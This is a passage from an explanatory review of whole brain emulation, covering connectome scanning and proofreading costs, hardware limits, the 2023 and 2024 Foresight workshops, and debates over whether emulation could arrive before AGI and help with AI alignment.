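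Fruit flies provide the best evidence on the other side. Using the adult connectome, researchers have built models of the entire fly brain that correctly predict how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. In larval zebrafish, a model constrained by wiring accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Wiring evidently determines much of a circuit's activity, at least when the circuit's function is fairly simple and already known. But inferring a whole animal's behaviour from a scan remains "an unsolved challenge", according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, calls this the functionalization problem.

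Emulating a human brain may require inferring function from structure. Wiring can be mapped in dead tissue over as many years as necessary, but activity has to be recorded in a living brain, and physical limits make it very unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect the mapping of large brains to progress much further than recording from them. The larger the brain, the more an emulation would depend on this inference.

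### Scanning a whole brain

The roadmap's optimism has held up best for scanning, though only for small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Faster electron microscopes and AI that traces neurons account for most of the fall. Researchers now have complete, proofread connectomes of a female fruit fly's brain and of a male's entire central nervous system. Several teams have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains and are still correcting the reconstructions.

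The largest detailed maps of mammalian brain tissue cover about a cubic millimetre. The mouse map contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human map, they have fully proofread 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. A whole human brain is over a million times larger than the human sample.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Proofreading it, which means correcting the software's mistakes, would cost $7–21 billion, at least twenty times as much. The low end of that range is about $100 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same price per neuron, proofreading a human connectome would cost over $8 trillion.

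Better software could change this quickly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods have cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more and brought the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's total would fall from billions of dollars to perhaps half a billion. But so far these gains apply to volumes of around a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider proofreading an important bottleneck for mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes.

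Expansion microscopy is another way to reduce proofreading. It swells preserved tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses. Researchers can give each neuron its own combination of molecular labels, so software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of the same cell. The method can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopy mostly cannot do, so it might also help with inferring function from structure. A rough calculation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that scanning a human brain this way in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue.

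*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects that connectomes will cost around $1 per neuron by 2030. It treats $1 billion (about $14 per neuron) as the threshold for a mouse connectome and $100 billion (about $1.20 per neuron) as the threshold for a human one. The projection looks ambitious, because the cost fell about 165-fold in roughly forty years and would have to fall another hundredfold in about five.

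Storage is a lesser problem. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression so far shrinks such images by up to 128 times, which would leave roughly 16 to 22 million terabytes.

### Running the model

Computers can already run networks nearly as large as a human brain if the neurons are simple. These runs use large clusters of graphics processors, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility studies. The simulations show that a machine can handle that many neurons and connections, but the wiring is not copied from a real brain, because nobody has a human connectome. A single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

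The main hardware bottlenecks in emulating mammalian brains are now memory and interconnect (how fast chips can exchange data), whereas Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be the main limit. A neuron may connect to cells stored on many other chips, so processors can sit idle while signals travel between chips.

Estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that memory limits a mouse brain simulation more than computing speed does. They estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the model treats it as a single point or divides it into five compartments. A whole mouse brain then needs around 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one leading chip of 2025 could supply. It also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but that chip had only 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over at least four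 to seven of them.

If human neurons needed the same amount each, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory, or roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. A large data centre has that many. The assumption that somebody can build a powerful enough computer therefore looks safe for simple neuron models, as long as the chips can communicate fast enough. It looks much less safe at finer levels of detail. By the roadmap's estimates, tracking small molecules takes ten million times as much computing as modelling neurons that simply fire, so whether the assumption holds still depends on scale separation.

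### What is missing, and what would count as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of runs. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 report describes what limits today's models, mostly of small animals, while Sandberg estimated what would be the last obstacle to a human emulation. Even so, work on the worm and the fly suggests that he was right to be most uncertain about neuroscience.

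No method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. In larval zebrafish, the best recordings cover about 80% of the brain, but usually too slowly to catch single spikes. In mice, they cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Researchers also very rarely have recordings and a connectome from the same animal. Recordings alone are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because many different settings can produce the same activity. To tell these settings apart, experimenters have to switch chosen neurons on or off, for example with light, and see which others respond.

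With so few data to check against, it is easy to overrate a model that looks lifelike. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a standard they call a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include before it can count as an emulation at all. It covers seven features:

- how accurate the wiring is
- what share of the neurons the model includes
- how many types of cell it distinguishes
- whether connections change with experience
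- how finely it models each neuron
- how it handles neuromodulators
- how short its time steps are

Under the standard, a model must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons to count as a "whole brain" model. An emulation that meets the standard may still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on how well its predictions match the animal.

Today's fly models do very well on wiring and on the share of neurons they include, but badly on neuromodulators, which most brain models still leave out. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models of several species on ten features, none scored highly on all of them, and some features did not appear in any model. Connecting a fly model to a virtual body and watching it walk or groom would not make up for these gaps, since a simulation can produce the right movements through mechanisms the fly doesn't use. A better test would be to disturb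 the model and the living fly in the same way and compare their responses. The fly and zebrafish emulations that the Allen Institute expects by 2034 would need to pass tests like that to count as emulations.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend two efforts. The first is to collect as much data as possible on worms, flies and larval zebrafish, measuring wiring, activity and molecules in the same individuals. Modellers could then remove one detail at a time to find out which ones matter, and could learn the rules that connect structure to function. The second is to develop the technology for mammals, including cheaper connectomes and computers with enough memory and faster links between chips. According to the summary, emulating a brain with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade.

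The plan for mammals depends on rules learned in small animals, because nobody expects to record a whole mouse or human brain in enough detail to learn them directly. Thiergart was unsure how reliably lessons from a simpler animal would transfer. A mouse or human brain may have cell types or ways of using neuromodulators that a fly brain lacks, and researchers would have to discover these from recordings of only part of the brain.

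## Why the priorities changed: the 2023 workshop and what followed

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that some of the reasons for emulation would disappear if AI came first, but by 2023 that prospect had become the main reason to hurry. On 22 and 23 May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make AGI less dangerous. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies.

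The argument for hurrying is that an emulation would have human values because it would be a copy of a human brain, whereas an AGI might not. Getting an AI system to want what people want is called alignment, and many participants feared that nobody would solve it in time. Emulated researchers could work on it at the speed of software. The Foresight Institute set out three conditions for this strategy to work:

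- AGI must not be extremely close.
- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly.
- Speeding it up must not create other risks or ethical problems.

Sandberg called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" He looked for areas where research could go faster and urged the field to think about ethics and security early. He was optimistic about collaboration between disciplines but cautious about the difficulties.

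### Estimates from five years to fifty

Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome was the most optimistic. He discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought scanning every synapse could take less than a year and cost under $100 million. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, would then learn how the brain's structure works, much as they have learned human language. Training a model this way would avoid the structure-to-function problem, because researchers would not have to work out the biology. McIntyre wanted to try it on simpler brains first.

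Dalrymple presented what he called a concrete plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. A team would slice a preserved brain, expand the slices, attach fluorescent labels to the proteins in its membranes, and photograph the slices with light microscopes. To learn how structure relates to activity, the team would also experiment on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. AI would help fill in whatever the scan could not show.

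Other speakers thought plans like these left out too much of the brain. Renaud Jolivet pointed out that there are hardly any computational models of glia. Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the neuron pairs in *C. elegans* whose activity is correlated, and he suspected that chemical signals outside the synapses explain many of the other correlations. But two neurons can also be active together because both respond to a third, so the finding is less decisive than it sounds.

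One group proposed a model that would include glia and signalling outside synapses. It wanted $3 million for a first attempt and expected a complete model to take 50 years. The group was aiming for a physiologically accurate nervous system, so its disagreement with McIntyre and Dalrymple over dates is partly about how much detail an emulation needs.

### What the scan would cost

Dalrymple worked out the cost of his plan a few months later, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the online dialogue with Sandberg and Thiergart. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cm³. Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 m³. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second. So the scan needs:

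1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time would take roughly 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, before any spending on research or staff.

A participant in the dialogue suggested that mass production would make the microscopes much cheaper. If the price falls by 20% each time the number of microscopes doubles, the last ones would cost 1.4% of the original price after the 19 doublings from one microscope to 600,000. This estimate is too generous because $200,000 is today's price, not the price of the first light-sheet microscope. If a thousand already existed, only about nine doublings would remain, and the last batch would still cost about 13% of today's price.

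Dalrymple's cheaper option uses X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. X-rays penetrate deep into tissue and produce images much faster. He started from a scan time of 600 seconds per cubic millimetre of expanded tissue and assumed that engineers could make this ten times faster. The scan would then take about 3,000 years on one beamline (his inputs give closer to 3,600), or ten years on 300 beamlines, which would cost $3 billion at $10 million each.

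Dalrymple thought an emulation would probably need the densities of dozens of membrane proteins, but X-rays can't measure that many because they can distinguish very few kinds of label. The $3 billion option therefore works only if researchers can infer which proteins a neuron has from its shape and location.

At the workshop, Logan Collins of Washington University had estimated that a single optimised beamline could image a human brain in about a year, over 3,000 times less beamline time than Dalrymple's estimate. Part of the gap comes from Collins's assumption of 4-fold tissue expansion, which gives about 21 times less volume to scan than Dalrymple's. Each point in the image would then represent 75 nanometres of the original brain, which Dalrymple thought might be enough for a rough connectome but not for measuring synapses.

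The rest of the gap, a factor of about 170, comes from imaging speed. To finish in a year, Collins's beamline would have to image a cubic millimetre of expanded tissue in about a third of a second, whereas Dalrymple hoped for 60 seconds. Dalrymple guessed that Collins had been optimistic in combining several possible improvements, though he had seen claims that a 100-fold speed-up was feasible. Even a 100-fold speed-up would leave the beamline about 17 times too slow. Collins later told readers of the dialogue that he had made new estimates for 11-fold expansion.

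### Small grants and a second roadmap

The money available in 2023 was on a very different scale. Participants formed groups, proposed projects and voted for the best, and the Foresight Institute gave the top three a total of $6,000:

- $3,000 went towards a workshop to write a survey comparing ways to scan neurons, synapses and membrane proteins.
- $2,000 paid someone to write a full specification for an experiment that would upload the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory had survived.
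- $1,000 went towards a map of how brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from a living brain or write signals to it, might help with AI safety.

Participants also broadly agreed that the 2008 roadmap needed an update. They planned the update's chapters and aimed to publish it at the 2024 workshop, but it wasn't ready by then. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reported that a group including Sandberg and Thiergart was still working on it in May 2024 and expected to need a few more months.

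The second roadmap does not seem to have come out. In November 2024, Max Schons and Isaak Freeman began work on what became the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons explained that nobody had yet pulled together the advances since 2008. Sandberg called the report "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on the 2008 roadmap, so it has in effect taken the second roadmap's place.

The 2024 workshop, in Berkeley, California, drew about sixty people and covered much more than emulation. Sandberg gave a talk called "Naysayers are Your Unpaid Focus Group", in which he suggested answering critics with clearer measures of success. Participants compared four ways in which neuroscience might make AGI safer, and made what Rao called ballpark estimates of their cost:

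| Approach | What it involves | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | Copying a human brain from a detailed scan | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation | Training a model on recordings of a person's behaviour and brain activity | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Improving people's thinking or connecting them to AI | over $1 billion | over 5 years |
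| Prosocial AI | Building traits such as empathy into AI systems | $1 million | 3 years |

Not everyone agreed on these figures. The group working on low-fidelity emulation suggested up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model, not seven.

Low-fidelity emulation appeals to people who expect AGI soon, but it weakens the reason for preferring emulations. A model trained to match someone's behaviour is a simulation in the 2008 roadmap's terms, unless it also reproduces the causes of that behaviour. Thiergart had raised this problem in the dialogue when the host suggested training a large AI model to predict brain activity. She worried that the model might match the recordings while working differently inside, and behave unpredictably in new situations.

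### Is AGI far enough away?

An informal survey at the 2023 workshop found a wide range of views on when AGI would arrive, with a trend towards taking short timelines seriously. Thiergart told the meeting that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, forecast AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. If AGI took a decade longer than five to ten years, it would still come before most dates for emulation. Sandberg's median was 2064, and Schons's optimistic estimate for a first human emulation is the late 2040s. Even Dalrymple's plan, with unlimited money, aimed only for some time before 2040.

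So the first condition probably fails, unless governments or companies hold AGI back.

### Could emulation go much faster?

AI has already sped up some of the work. In the dialogue, one participant ranked the steps by how soon AI could take them over. Tracing neurons through images came first, because AI had been doing much of it since 2017. Next came modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome, followed by steering microscopes to collect more information from less light. Designing the microscopes would be harder to automate, and running the factories that build and repair them would be hardest.

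Another participant worried more about connecting the steps into a working cycle than about any single step. Researchers have to run an experiment on living tissue, scan the tissue, build a model, compare the model with the experiment, and use the differences to decide what to try next. When the model is wrong, the cause could be a bug, a bad scan, a bad recording, or some part of the biology that nobody thought to measure. AI assistants could check for the first three quickly. But a team might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits the data, and never find out what is missing.

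Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids. They are small enough for researchers to record all their activity while they are alive, then scan them and test whether the scan predicts the recording. But an organoid doesn't do anything, as the host pointed out, so there is no behaviour or memory to check.

Sandberg had proposed a method that needs no real tissue, the "neural pretty-printer". It would turn an artificial neural network whose workings are known into realistic simulated brain tissue, simulate a scan of it, and test whether software could recover the original network. This is a good way to catch errors in the software, but it can't reveal missing biology because the simulated tissue contains only what its designers already know about.

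Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all the thinking. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and at least two batches would probably be necessary. Validating the method on a mouse and then scanning a human would each take another two to four months. The total is about six months if everything works the first time, and could easily be more than a year.

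That would be much earlier than 2064, so the second condition looks achievable in principle. But most of the speedup would come from AGI itself, which is too late for a strategy that needs emulations before AGI.

### Would partial progress make AI more dangerous?

The 2023 participants knew that learning how people think might also help developers build AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this worry to argue against the whole project. It accepts that a finished human emulation would be extremely useful, but argues that researchers would first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or the tools to make them. AI developers could use these to build more powerful systems that lack human values. The post concludes that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would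 do harm, and that most projects that make serious progress will end up in that range.

The post also considers ways to avoid the problem. A secret project might prevent leaks, but emulation is probably too big for one isolated group. A team could leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, but its copy might be accurate for only about thirty seconds and would be about as useful as existing language models. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes the copy more capable but not more human. A company called Flourish is already a likely customer for partial results. It has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

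It is hard to say how much AI developers would gain. The 2026 memo reviews about twenty major advances in deep learning and concludes that only two, the idea of a neural network and the type of network used to recognise images, came directly from neuroscience. On that basis, it estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. The Forum post's argument does not depend on this history, which it explains by saying that neuroscience has not advanced far enough to be worth copying. Both could be right, in which case a small research programme is fairly safe because it achieves little, but becomes more dangerous as it starts to succeed.

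Sandberg and Peter Eckersley had considered other dangers in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects on society more gradual. They also tentatively favoured open research, provided that people could secure the computers running emulations. But they were mainly concerned with what finished emulations would do, and openness looks like a mistake if unfinished ones are the bigger danger.

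The third condition also covers ethics. The Foresight Institute's report lists failed uploads, stolen data, the treatment of virtual laboratory animals and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. Moving faster would leave less time to resolve these issues.

### The 2026 memo

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concluded that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. The main reason is timing, but the paper also gives reasons to doubt that emulations would be much use if they did arrive. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and ordinary AI would cost even less. An emulation could think perhaps five times as fast as a person, which is far too little to make up the difference.

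An emulation might not be trustworthy either. Drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's personality, so a slightly inaccurate copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would face circumstances that no human has.

That leaves one situation in which the author thought emulations could matter, a worldwide moratorium on AGI that might collapse before they were ready. Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulations take *T* months to build, and that earlier investment saves Δ months. The investment makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses during the months saved, which has a probability of about

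*h*Δ*e*^(−*hT*)

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). The author estimated that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9%, and used 0.3% as a more realistic figure. The author then put the chance of a moratorium in which emulations are useful at 1%, and assumed that having them in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by ten percentage points. Multiplying these together gives:

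0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. Most of these inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks a useful moratorium is ten times as likely should multiply the answer by ten. The first $10 million does about five times as much good per dollar, and the author thought an investment of that size might be worthwhile. The author wrote the memo with help from the AI model Claude, which produced most of the appendices, including the detailed estimates of computing costs.

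The best reply came in a discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, from a commenter who wants more connectomes whether or not they lead to emulations. On this view, the brain has a fairly uniform learning system, mostly in the cortex, and a separate tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. AI developers would mainly want to copy the learning system, and neuroscientists have already studied its parts in thousands of smaller experiments, so a whole-brain map would add little danger. The commenter argues that alignment researchers need to understand the drives. Biologists carefully describe only about ten of these groups a year, and a connectome would help them choose which to study first.

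The post's author said this view might be right about connectomics but still distrusted the trade, because AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra AI progress in exchange for safety benefits that never came. The memo's author had already granted that neuroscience could produce useful findings about human values long before anyone finishes an emulation. But the calculation counts only the benefit of having emulations sooner, so it gives no reason to stop funding connectomes for what they might reveal about human drives.
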